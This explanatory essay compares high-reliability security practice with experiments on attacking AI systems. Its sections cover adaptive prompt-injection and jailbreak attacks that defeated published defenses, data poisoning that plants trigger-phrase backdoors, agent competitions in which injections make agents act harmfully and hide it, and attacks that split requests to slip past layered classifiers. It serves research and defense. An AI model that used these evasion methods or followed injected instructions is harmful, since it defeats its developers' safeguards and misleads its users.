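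CISA's tests support the diagnosis, since the red teams relied on deceived employees, a missing patch, exposed credentials and a leftover means of access. An organization that followed the six principles would have fewer of these weaknesses. But unlike a reactor, an attacker can study the people running the system. Repeating an order back catches a misheard word but not a forged order in the correct form. Forceful backup fails if an intruder controls both people's accounts.

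Winnefeld and his co-authors report that the military repelled more than 30 million known malicious attacks between September 2014 and June 2015, and that fewer than 0.1 percent of those that got through compromised any system. The large number of failed attacks is weak evidence of good defenses, because an automated probe takes almost no effort. The count also leaves out intrusions that nobody noticed. The red teams' later difficulties are better evidence of improvement, but the Pentagon was also changing its technology, so nobody can say how much the principles contributed.

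### Asking security managers

In *Peering through the lens of high-reliability theory* (*Information Systems Journal*, 2023), Hassandoust and Johnston studied the connection between HRO habits and security. They first interviewed 20 security professionals at American organizations that they classed as HROs. They used the interviews to refine a model, then tested it with a survey of US security professionals.

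In the model, mindfulness (the five HRO habits), organizational structure and the involvement of top managers support a firm's security practices, which are prevention, detection, response and mitigation. These practices produce a security culture, meaning shared assumptions and values about security. Hassandoust and Johnston conclude that the results support the model and that all three factors are important to the practices.

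However, the outcome is a culture rather than resistance to attack. The researchers also decided which organizations were HROs by asking other security professionals who had recently worked for or with them. These people may know an organization well, but they are judging its reputation, so one with an undetected intruder could easily qualify.

Some of the interview evidence is weak. The researchers illustrate reluctance to simplify by quoting someone who says that most organizations want their security operations to grow, so nobody is "looking to simplify things". That remark concerns the size of a department rather than the HRO habit of distrusting easy explanations. They illustrate sensitivity to operations with a manager who would "back off" from a control that made someone's job difficult. This may be sensible, since people evade controls that stop them working, but it could also mean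 removing a control that was stopping an attacker.

In surveys of this kind, answers on two topics can also be correlated because both depend on how much people like their employer. If that accounted for half the variation in answers about mindfulness and half the variation in answers about culture, the two sets of answers would have a correlation of 0.5 even if mindfulness had no effect on culture. Researchers have statistical checks for this, but an outcome that does not depend on the respondent's opinion is a better safeguard.

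### Ritual and resistance

An organization can also adopt the visible part of a practice without the part that makes it effective. *Safety Work versus the Safety of Work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes activities done in the name of safety from what prevents harm. An organization can do more of these activities without preventing more harm. For example, a "lessons learned" meeting after every incident may become a form that somebody fills in.

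Compulsory password changes are a measured example from security, although they did not come from HRO theory. *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter, 2010) studied more than 7,700 old university accounts whose owners were required to change their passwords regularly. Many fully met the requirement by making small, predictable changes. An offline attacker who knew an earlier password could work out 41 percent of the later ones within seconds.

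Training does not guarantee that employees will resist phishing either. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing emails to about 19,500 employees of a California health system over eight months. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course were no less likely to fall for the emails. Training that appeared when someone clicked lowered the failure rate by less than two percentage points.

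Some evidence links people's survey answers to their performance. Kathryn Parsons and colleagues (2017) gave 112 students a questionnaire about their security knowledge, attitudes and behavior, then tested whether they could recognize deceptive emails. Students who scored higher on the questionnaire did better on the test. But these were individual students in a laboratory, and recognizing deceptive emails is only a small part of defending an organization.

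No published study appears to show that organizations with stronger HRO habits, measured beforehand, hold out better against a red team. The NRC has both inspected nuclear plants' working practices and staged attacks on the plants, but failures are so rare that comparing failure rates would be difficult. If good habits cut the failure rate per exercise from 6 to 3 percent, a study would need about 750 exercises in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, which is roughly 45 years of exercises at the 2025 rate. Researchers would need far fewer exercises if they recorded how far the attackers got and how soon the guards noticed them. The equivalent measure on a computer network would be the time until somebody detects the red team, which CISA's testers already know.

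## Experiments on machine-learning systems under attack

Machine learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following human-written rules, is a rich source of controlled evidence about what an adversary changes. Researchers can attack a program 33 times in seconds, as many times as American nuclear sites held mock battles in all of 2025. They can then restore an exact copy, repair it and attack again. The programs have no crews, so these experiments cannot show whether HRO habits still work under attack, but researchers can remove one of the six conditions and measure the damage.

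### Average error and worst-case error

Developers usually test a program on examples like those it will meet in ordinary use. Let *x* be an input such as a photograph, *y* the correct label and *f*(*x*) the program's answer. The loss *L* is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The average error is

E[*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*)],

where E stands for the average over examples drawn at random from some distribution. Now let an attacker add to each input any change *δ* from an allowed set Δ. The worst-case error is

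E[max *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*)],

where the maximum is over every *δ* in Δ. An input now counts as a failure if even one allowed change, out of perhaps trillions, leads to a wrong answer. A program can therefore have an average error near zero and a worst-case error near 100 percent.

Adding random noise to the inputs reveals little about the worst case. Suppose a simple program multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by either +1 or −1, adds them up, and labels the image "cat" if the total is above zero. For one photograph, the total is 50. If noise moves each pixel up or down by 0.01, the changes mostly cancel, and the total typically shifts by about 1 (0.01 × √10,000). Noise would need to shift it fifty times as far to change the label, which will never happen in practice. But an attacker who knows the signs can move every pixel in the direction that lowers the total. The total then falls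 by 100 (0.01 × 10,000) to −50, although no pixel has changed by more than it did under random noise.

In this example, an attacker who chooses the changes instead of leaving them to chance has an advantage over noise equal to the square root of the number of inputs. The advantage is 100 here, and would be nearly 400 for a small color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Real networks are more complicated, but in 2015 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that they respond to small changes similarly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

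The set Δ of allowed changes has the same role as a nuclear plant's design basis threat, and a low worst-case error within Δ is no evidence of how the system handles changes outside it. For photographs, researchers often allow only changes too small for people to notice. Text has no equally natural limit, since an attacker can type anything.

### Image classifiers, 2013 to 2020

Most early research on deliberately altered inputs, called adversarial examples, used programs that label images. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) dates the field from papers published in 2013 and 2014. Many defenses followed, and other researchers regularly broke them with variants of simple existing attacks. In 2017, for instance, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods of detecting altered images.

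Some defenses looked strong because they interfered with the test. The usual attack programs follow the gradient, a calculation of how to change each pixel to increase the model's error fastest. A defense that scrambled this calculation stopped the standard attack, but inputs that could fool the model still existed. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner worked around the scrambling and found such inputs.

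Training a program on a fixed set of altered images also failed once attackers made new ones. Developers had more success when they searched for the worst change again at every step of training, so that the program always learned from attacks on its current version. This method amounts to minimizing the worst-case error directly. The resulting programs had meaningful protection, but only against the kinds of change that the search covered.

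### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, face two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get help that the developer wants the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in something the model will read for its user, such as a web page or an email. Nasr and colleagues complain that people who built defenses against these attacks repeated a mistake made earlier with image classifiers, because they used static tests, often with lists of old attacks, or ran standard attack programs without adjusting them to the defense.

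To see how much this mattered, the researchers adaptively attacked 12 published defenses, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Their programs generated an attack, measured how well it worked, and used the result to generate a better one. The researchers also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defenses.

Most of the defenses failed in over 90 percent of test cases. Two of them make the user's real request more prominent to the model. Fixed attacks succeeded against these in as few as 1 percent of cases, and adaptive attacks in more than 95 percent. For a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2 percent with fixed attacks to 96 percent with adaptive ones. Four other defenses were separate programs that screen text for attacks, and the best of them failed in 71 percent of cases. These figures are the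 shares of cases in which the attacker eventually succeeded, so they are not comparable to success rates per attempt.

The experiment tests how defenses perform against an attacker that learns. One defense, MELON, relies partly on a hidden check. An attack program succeeded in 76 percent of cases without information about the design and in 95 percent with full information, so secrecy provided only limited protection.

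Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could fail, not how many resources that would take. They mostly tested the defenses one at a time, on benchmarks that varied between defenses. They also concede that screening programs are useful against unskilled attackers. The 96 percent rate therefore shows that the original 2 percent was no guide to how often a determined attacker would succeed, but it does not mean that 96 percent of real attacks would work.

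### Go programs after hardening

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that won over 97 percent of its games against KataGo, a leading program for the board game Go, running at superhuman settings. The opponent does not play Go well, but it tricks KataGo into serious blunders, typically by getting it to misjudge a group of stones that forms a ring. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help. These attacks worked even though Go ought to be an easy place to build a program that resists them, since the rules limit what an opponent can do, the best programs play far better than any human, and every game they train on is a contest.

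Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of hardening the Go program KataGo against attack. KataGo's developer had already tried one of them, adding positions from the attack to the program's training starting in December 2022. The hardened KataGo never lost to the original opponent. But further training raised that opponent's win rate from zero to 92 percent, using only 8 percent of the computing power that had gone into the defense. Another opponent won 91 percent of its games with an unrelated attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

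For nine rounds, the researchers then trained an attacker against the current defender and a new defender against that attacker. The last defender beat the earlier attackers in well over 90 percent of games. But a new attacker that had never played against the intermediate versions won 81 percent of its games against the last defender, after training with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power. The researchers also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, which had the same weakness.

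Hardening made KataGo harder to beat. KataGo examines a number of possible continuations before each move, and 64 are enough for superhuman play. The original attack won 97 percent of games against an unhardened version that examined 4,096. When KataGo examined 65,536, the best attacker won 56 percent against the May 2024 version, and the final attacker in the arms race won 42 percent against the last defender. A program that loses about half its games to such a crude plan still has a serious flaw.

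Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. A beginner who has had the defense explained will recognize the pattern in other shapes, but KataGo seems to have learned only the particular shapes it saw. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible. A program that practices only against a copy of itself is unlikely to explore positions that the copy would never create. Crews that train only against colleagues who have read the same manual may have a similar problem.

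As in the retests of language-model defenses, the attackers could adapt while the defense stayed fixed. They could also query a frozen copy of KataGo's network as often as they liked, which a tournament opponent could not do.

### Counting poisoned documents

An adversary can also act before anyone uses a model. Developers train language models on large amounts of text from the web, where anyone can publish. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in that text, often to create a backdoor, which changes the model's behavior only when a trigger phrase appears in its input. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the phrase. Poisoning also makes the training text an unreliable signal, because the model learns from the false material.

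Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of a model's training text to poison it, which would make large models hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. These ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the larger models trained on proportionally more text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set to try to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger.

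The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but did not work reliably at any size with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. If the attacker had needed 0.1 percent, as an earlier experiment assumed, that model would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share when the researchers trained finished models further, using a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

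A few hundred pages of random text scattered through billions of words of training data would have no noticeable effect, because they don't push the model in any consistent direction. The poisoned documents all train the model toward the same behavior, much as the chosen pixel changes all shift a classifier's output in the same direction.

The largest of these models is small by current standards, and gibberish, which the researchers chose because they could measure it during training, is an easy behavior to teach. They did not test whether such a backdoor survives later safety training, and in a related experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened one. They also started with the poisoned documents already in the training set, so they did not measure how hard it is to get them past a developer's filters. Souly and colleagues point out that the defender has an advantage because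 the attacker has to commit to the documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

### Public competitions on AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can act, for example by sending email, editing code or operating a browser. Prompt injection is more dangerous for an agent than for a chatbot, because the hidden instructions can make the agent send a payment or delete a file. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in March and April 2025 to attack agents built from 22 models. The organizer, Gray Swan, reports that attacks succeeded many times against every model. They succeeded in 1.47 percent of chats with the most resistant one, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

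A second competition late that year added the requirement that an attack both make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. According to Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A successful attack misleads both the agent, which trusts a forged message, and the user, who trusts the agent's report.

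The models look much weaker when measured per scenario. Participants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35 percent, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Averages over scenarios can also hide large differences between them. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a contest between attacking and defending programs. In the organizers' own trial for the contest, a basic attack succeeded over 70 percent of the time in seven of 21 scenarios and never in three.

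Dziemian and colleagues also tried the successful attacks on other models, which gives a rough test of independent checks and of Dietterich's advice to combine diverse models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the other models, even though most came from different companies. Attacks that had beaten weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones, and none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, worked on Opus 4.5. A weak model therefore adds little protection against attacks that beat a strong one, though a strong model can catch much of what gets past a weak one.

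Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Few real attackers would know as much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. However, participants had only one turn and could not respond to what the agent did next. A few skilled participants also produced a large share of the successes, so a different group might have had different rates.

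### Newer models and stronger attackers

Attacks that worked in 2025 often fail on newer models. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports no successes in 140 multi-step attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and none in 40 attempts to reproduce well-known earlier attacks. Zero successes in 140 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2 percent. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) found that two earlier methods of training an attacking program no longer produced any successful attacks against leading models, so the program had nothing to learn from.

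Gray Swan has continued to run its competition, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that fewer than 1 percent of the attacks carried over from the competition now succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

That Google DeepMind team then built a stronger attacker, made up of sixteen agents that work in pairs, share notes, and can look up the best attempts so far. They get 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios, and they succeed if the target model takes an irrelevant action that nobody asked for. The table shows the attack success rate per scenario, in percent, for four of the seven models tested.

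| Model under attack | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 tries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 tries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 13 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 95 | 99 |

Gemini 4 Argon is a great improvement on its predecessors, but it stopped looking perfect when the researchers used an equally capable attacker. A success rate therefore depends on both the model and the attacker, and it goes out of date when either improves. Kimi K3 and the other two downloadable models in the experiment did far worse than their general abilities would suggest.

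The results also bear on whether attackers run out of good ideas faster than they learn, which Littlewood and colleagues could not settle in 1993. Gemini 4 Argon lost 13 of 100 scenarios in the first 150 tries and 21 of the remaining 87 in the next 170. The increase in the rate is consistent with the agents learning from their failures, but with so few scenarios it could be due to chance.

*Agent Against Agent* (2026) reports that an automated attacker beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 28.6 percent of cases with one try and 42.9 percent with ten. If each try had an independent 28.6 percent chance of success in every case, ten tries would have succeeded in about 97 percent of cases, so some cases must be much harder than others.

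Kurakin and colleagues made the test harsh in some respects. They switched off the protections that Google puts around its Gemini models, and they gave the attacker harmless actions as goals, which are harder for a model to recognize as an attack. In a separate comparison, they left the protections on, used explicitly malicious goals and allowed a weaker attacker 25 tries. That attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, or 7.5 percent, compared with 99 percent in the main test. Because the goals and the attacker also changed, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the protections.

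### Layers of safeguards

AI companies usually surround a model with several safeguards, such as one program that screens requests and another that screens answers. This arrangement depends on the checks being independent. *STACK* (2025) tests it on layers built from openly available safeguard models. The attackers worked on one layer at a time and combined the results. They succeeded 33 percent of the time even when they developed the attack elsewhere and had no contact with the target system beforehand.

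Anthropic has published more detailed measurements of its own layers, which guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how outside red-teamers attacked four successive versions for cash rewards. Each red-teamer looked for one method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions at least half as fully as an unprotected model would.

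In the oldest version, which screened requests and answers separately, red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. Four of these got answers to all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Attackers exploited the separation by spreading a request out or disguising an answer so that each half looked innocent. The next version judged the answer together with the request, and the one method that defeated it completely took 100 hours to find. In the latest version, red-teamers found a single high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts and 1,736 hours, and no method that got answers to all eight questions.

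At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, with roughly a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The rewards and questions had also changed between rounds, so the counts alone do not prove that the latest version is better, though it probably is. Its other gains are clearer. It needs less than 4 percent of the extra computing that the oldest version did, and it blocked only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, which matters because a safeguard that annoys honest users may be switched off.

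Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much the layers' failures overlap. One layer is a separate language model that reads the conversation. Another, called a probe, reads the main model's internal activity as that model writes. A probe and a separate model agreed less closely in their judgments than two separate models did, and combining them stopped more attacks than combining two separate models. NASA's advice to build backup parts on different technologies seems to carry over. The measurements used recorded attacks, however, and those attackers had not been trying to fool a probe.

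Some attackers are stronger than paid red-teamers. Expert teams outside the reward program, using automated tools and substantial effort, found methods that completely defeated an intermediate version of the defense. The UK AI Security Institute has reported an automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers, which human testers had completely defeated only once in more than 3,700 hours. Getting past the defenses can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74 percent to 32 percent under one attack that Cunningham and colleagues examined, and to 49 percent under another.

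### The effort a jailbreak takes

Several groups now directly measure the effort an attack takes, much as Littlewood and colleagues proposed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart and finds that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the newer one for some kinds of request. Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests, rose from minutes to several hours over successive models. The testers still found weaknesses in every system they examined.

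Differences between companies are at least as large. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested four leading models in July 2026 for the research nonprofit FAR.AI. They broke known jailbreaks into 67 components, combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and had experts assemble 500 more. An attack counted as universal if it worked on over 75 percent of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking.

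Of the random attacks, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5, and finding one cost about $58 on average. Only 18 were universal against Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. Expert guidance raised the counts to 385 of 500 for Grok and 231 of 500 for Gemini. No random or expert-guided attack was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one by this method, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000.

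This test was static because Timm and colleagues left out every method that adapts to the target. They call passing it a minimum standard, not a guarantee. The dollar figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. The comparison still shows that a developer can block a wide range of cheap attacks, since two have done so.

The same models do worse under other definitions of success. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests, in which at least four of five judge models had to agree that an attack had worked. The strongest type of attack succeeded on 5.0 percent of requests to Claude Fable 5 and 8.5 percent of those to Claude Opus 4.8. A model can therefore resist every universal jailbreak in one test and still answer hundreds of individual harmful requests in another. An attacker who needs reliable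 help through a long project would care more about universal jailbreaks, but another attacker may need only one harmful answer.

An attacker refused by one model can also try another. If any of the four would serve his purpose, he pays the lowest price, $58, so the $14,000 model protects the public only from what the $58 model cannot do.

### What laboratories leave out

In most of these experiments, the attacker can fail hundreds of times without anybody reacting. A company, however, can look for suspicious patterns across many requests. The UK AI Security Institute recommends this because its own automated attack is hard to stop by judging one exchange at a time. An agent swarm that makes 320 similar attempts should be easier to notice than a single clever message. The company can then ban the account, but how much this slows the attacker depends on how easily they can open another.

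Monitoring and banning users works best against jailbreaks, because the attacker has to use the company's own service. Someone preparing a prompt injection can practice on his own agent and send the finished version to the victim once. If the model is downloadable, he can practice on his own computer, where no company can see him.

Attackers in laboratory experiments also learn whether they have succeeded. Gray Swan's participants could submit an attack for judging, and a Go program gets the result of each game. Outside the laboratory, a person who wants instructions for a weapon may be unable to tell a correct answer from a confident wrong one, and would have to try the instructions to find out.

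Competitors also have different motives from real attackers. They earn prizes for any success on the organizers' list, so they go where success is easiest, whereas a thief wants one particular company's money. A developer therefore cannot use any of the success rates to predict how many attacks to expect in a year. The experiments also leave out some resources and methods, which makes real attackers look weaker than they are. A government could spend far more than a $40,000 prize fund, wait for months, or bribe an employee, and these experiments did not allow bribery.

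## What AI developers' safety documents assume about attackers

Before an AI company can call a model safe to release, it has to make assumptions about who will attack the model, how long they will keep trying and what they will want, because it can't learn these things from laboratory experiments. The leading developers now publish some of these assumptions, mostly in safety frameworks, which set rules for all of a company's models, and in system cards, which describe the testing of a particular model.

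### What a safety case contains

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, uses a British defense standard's definition of a safety case, which consists of a claim, an argument, evidence and a stated environment. Suppose an oil company claims that everyone on a platform can escape a fire. Its argument divides this into smaller claims about alarms, escape routes and lifeboats, and its evidence includes inspection records and evacuation drill times. The stated environment includes the weather and the number of people on board. If the company doubles the crew, the drill times remain accurate but no longer support the claim.

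Attackers are part of an AI model's environment, so evidence that a model resists attacks by bored teenagers may be sound and still not support a claim that it resists organized criminals.

Britain developed safety cases for nuclear sites and extended them to offshore oil after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case requires the operator to explain why a system is safe instead of ticking off a regulator's rules. But it can become paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

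Researchers began to adapt the method to advanced AI in 2024, and the UK AI Security Institute promoted it. In February 2025 the institute published principles for evaluating safeguards, in five steps that end with a safety case. The simplest argument, called inability, is that the model cannot give meaningful help with, say, a serious cyberattack, so it matters little who asks. Once a model can help, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will stop people from getting that help, and this argument depends on who those people are.

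### A worked example

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote out a full argument of this kind for an imaginary company. The company's top claim is that its assistant, with safeguards, adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. To support this, it argues that the assistant is dangerous only when novices use it to follow a particular route to harm, that its safeguards and repair policy keep this risk low, and that the safeguards will stay in place.

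A novice here is a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A plot counts as an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The company trains the model to refuse, screens requests and answers, checks users' identities and bans those who keep making suspicious requests. It also pays for reports of jailbreaks, retrains its models against known jailbreaks every 24 hours, and buys jailbreaks on the black market when a novice could afford them.

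The red team carries out an adaptive attack, in which members can send the assistant anything, work through a list of harmful requests in any order, and see a score after every answer they submit. They earn bonuses for success and own no shares in the company, which drops contractors who do much worse than the others. Each time the company would have banned an account, it adds a time penalty instead, because a real ban would waste testing time. The penalty is based on how long a separate team needs to get around the identity checks.

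The result is a curve for each tester showing how many harmful requests they got answered after a given time. This is close to the measure of effort that Littlewood and colleagues wanted in 1993. Clymer and colleagues then turn effort into risk. If *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* the damage from a successful one, the expected damage is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend and *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt of length *t* succeeds. Safeguards slow the attacker down. If a plot would take time *t* with an unprotected assistant, and evading the safeguards takes an extra time *E*, then

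*p*<sub>protected</sub>(*t* + *E*) = *p*<sub>unprotected</sub>(*t*).

The company calculates *R* with the protected assistant and subtracts what *R* would be with no assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose novices make 20 attempts a year, and each plot requires answers to 120 questions. Only those who finish can succeed, and each has a 10 percent chance. With an unprotected assistant, a novice gets two answers a day and finishes in 60 days. Half would persist that long, so one attempt a year succeeds on average. If evading the safeguards adds half a day per question, the plot takes 120 days. If only a tenth of novices would persist that long, successes fall to 0.2 a year. If 0.1 a year would have succeeded without any AI, the protected assistant adds another 0.1.

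Now suppose somebody finds a universal jailbreak that takes five minutes per question. It adds only ten hours to the plot, and successes go back up to nearly one a year. The safeguards in this example work entirely by taking so much time and effort to get around that people give up, so they fail once there is a quick way around them.

The model treats attempts as independent, but one skilled person can post a jailbreak that every novice can then use. This is a common-cause failure, and it means the argument must account for experts, whom it had left out. To address this, the company Clymer and colleagues describe keeps its red team working after release, lets it search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, and promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month of a forecast that risk will pass the threshold.

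One simulation tested whether a month is fast enough to respond to the sudden arrival of a universal jailbreak. Risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices still need time to carry out their plots. The promised one-month response begins only when the company notices the problem, so under the example settings the company has about two months to discover a jailbreak that its users may be keeping secret. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not lead more people to attempt such plots.

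The case deals with other attackers more briefly. It rules out data poisoning because nobody able to poison a model would plausibly want to help novices make pathogens. This argument about motive is fairly good, but it can't be strengthened by claiming that the attack is difficult, since a few hundred documents were enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The case also assumes that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards, but anyone who stole the model could remove them.

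Clymer and colleagues describe the assumptions of their risk model as "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative", and they call it a toy model with very uncertain numbers. They also say that the approach is hard to use where a few answers could do great harm, or where harm could follow within days. Being too conservative is also a problem, because a company that keeps raising false alarms will restrict useful products needlessly. Still, a reader who doubts the two-week minimum or the $30,000 limit can see which number to change.

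### OpenAI's documents

Actual developers rarely give such numbers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies. Most of these policies define levels of capability at which a model could cause severe harm and set out stronger protections for models that reach them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) calls its two levels High and Critical, and defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

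GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI considers attackers ranging from small operations to well-resourced ones. They may try repeatedly, split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces across several accounts, or take over a trusted customer's account. OpenAI also plans for the possibility that the model itself attacks someone when no user has asked it to.

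For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's High level concerns a novice working with a known pathogen, and its Critical level concerns an expert working on a new one. OpenAI has built its safeguards for the High level and is preparing for the Critical level. It hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated help, tailored to each problem that comes up, so it worries less about a single answer getting past one safeguard. The two-week minimum in the Clymer case rests on a similar idea. This assumption gets weaker as models improve, since an attacker may need fewer exchanges with a better model to get the same help.

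OpenAI tested Astra against both fixed and adaptive attacks. On the fixed set, Astra refused 97.3 percent of high-risk biological requests, compared with 5.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison exaggerates Astra's improvement, because attacking programs had written the prompts specifically to beat earlier models. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognize the attacks it trained on.

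A second test used attackers that could adjust over several turns. When attackers had *n* attempts, the model passed only if it resisted all *n*.

Unlike customers, OpenAI's own red team could also read the model's reasoning and its safeguards' internal rules. It found new jailbreaks, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside companies received more access than ordinary users, including information about which safeguard had blocked an attack. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, which require an attack to bypass the policies broadly and leave the model capable enough to be useful.

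Part of the automated testing took an estimated 200,000 hours on chips equivalent to an Nvidia A100, or about 23 years on one chip, excluding the attacking programs. This is a serious effort, but it can't be converted into the number of weeks an attacker would need. The testers' work was easier because they could read the model's reasoning, but an attacker might have a better idea on the first day. The imaginary company in the Clymer case would also estimate how many people would persist for the number of weeks needed.

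The card publicly summarizes an internal report, leaving out details that would be useful to attackers. This is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from seeing all of the evidence behind OpenAI's conclusion about its safeguards.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic described attackers most clearly in the standard it called ASL-3, which it first applied to a released model in May 2025. An earlier version of the company's policy, preserved in ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, applied the standard to models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons of mass destruction. A higher threshold covered models that could help state weapons programs. Anthropic wanted its safeguards to withstand persistent attempts by attackers with realistic access and resources.

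The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), organizes the company's assessments around Risk Reports. According to *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*, the company publishes one every three to six months, covering its models' capabilities, the threats and the protections, and outside experts must review the assessment under certain conditions. Regular reports are useful because attackers improve even when the model stays the same.

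Anthropic also varies its assumptions by customer. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is for general use and will not perform certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is less restricted, so its safety depends more on choosing customers well. An attacker could break into an approved customer's account or try to pass as a suitable customer, as the person who planted the XZ Utils backdoor passed as a helpful volunteer.

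Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise sets capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the 2025 version referred to attackers with low to medium resources. Google uses safety cases more explicitly than any other developer. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* notes that an internal governance body must review and approve a safety case before Google deploys a model broadly. Such a framework mainly sets out a procedure, and details such as how many attempts an attacker gets belong in each model's safety case.

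The table compares the assumptions about people who misuse a model through its normal interface. Theft of the model is a separate matter.

| | Clymer and colleagues | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, ASL-3 (2025) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers included | Novices acting alone | Biology: novices with known pathogens. Hacking: small and well-resourced groups, and the model itself | People or groups with basic technical training | Weapons of mass destruction: actors with low to medium resources |
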